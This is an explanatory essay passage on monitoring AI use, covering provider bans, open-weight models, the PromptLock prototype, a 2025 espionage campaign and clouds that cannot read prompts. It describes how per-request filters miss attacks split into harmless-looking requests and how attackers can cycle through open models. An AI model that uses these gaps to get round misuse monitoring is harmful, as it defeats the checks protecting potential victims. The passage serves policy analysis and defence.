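Monitoring also gives a few companies power over who may use AI. They can ban customers without a court order, and they bar whole countries for legal or political reasons. An Iranian dissident who needs help with a censored subject is shut out along with the Iranian security services. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its most powerful cybersecurity features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This may well be safer than giving everyone access at once, but OpenAI decides whom to trust, and a large bank has a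 better chance of being chosen than a school's only IT worker.

Open-weight models let defenders work without a provider's permission. The Chinese group pretended to be testing clients' security, which many honest security firms do, and it relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools. If Anthropic blocked every request that resembled the group's, it would also block many of those firms. A firm that runs its own model avoids this problem and doesn't have to send a client's confidential data to another company.

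PromptLock is an example of this freedom. Raz and colleagues used open models to build a working prototype and study how to detect it. If they had used a company's hosted model, the company might have mistaken their requests for a real attack and closed their account. But attackers have the same freedom, and they can keep trying different models until one works.

### When the cloud cannot read the prompts

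The privacy that Private Cloud Compute gives its users also stops Apple from searching their requests for someone planning a crime.

| What the provider can do | Ordinary AI cloud | Cloud that cannot read prompts | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | Yes | Yes, with an automatic filter | Only through the model's training, which the owner can change |
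| Connect one user's requests over several days | Yes | No, if the system works like Apple's | No |
| Ban a user for misuse | Yes | Only with evidence from elsewhere | No |
| Replace a faulty model for everyone | Yes | Yes | No |

A cloud provider that cannot read prompts can therefore keep two of the four abilities. Its servers could run a classifier beside the model, refuse a dangerous request and delete it immediately, so that no person saw it. This might stop someone who openly asked for malware. It would probably not have stopped the 2025 espionage campaign, because the individual requests looked harmless and Anthropic found the group through its sustained activity.

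The protected hardware could keep a running score for each account to catch such a group without the company's staff reading its prompts. It would reveal nothing to staff until the score passed a limit, and then perhaps only the account's name. Apple's current system could not do this because its servers store nothing and cannot identify which user sent a request.

Users would also have to trust whoever decided what raised the score. A government could order the company to look for political opinions instead of malware. A public log like Apple's would record that the software had changed, but a classifier consists largely of learned numbers, so a researcher who inspected it might not be able to tell what it was trained to detect.

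A company could instead decide service by service whether to monitor. A model that summarises emails gives an attacker little help, so the company could run it where nobody can read the prompts. It could reserve monitoring for models that can carry out long attacks by themselves. But the most capable models are also useful for private matters. Someone who wanted the best available answer about a lump under their skin would have to ask a monitored model or accept a less capable, unmonitored one.
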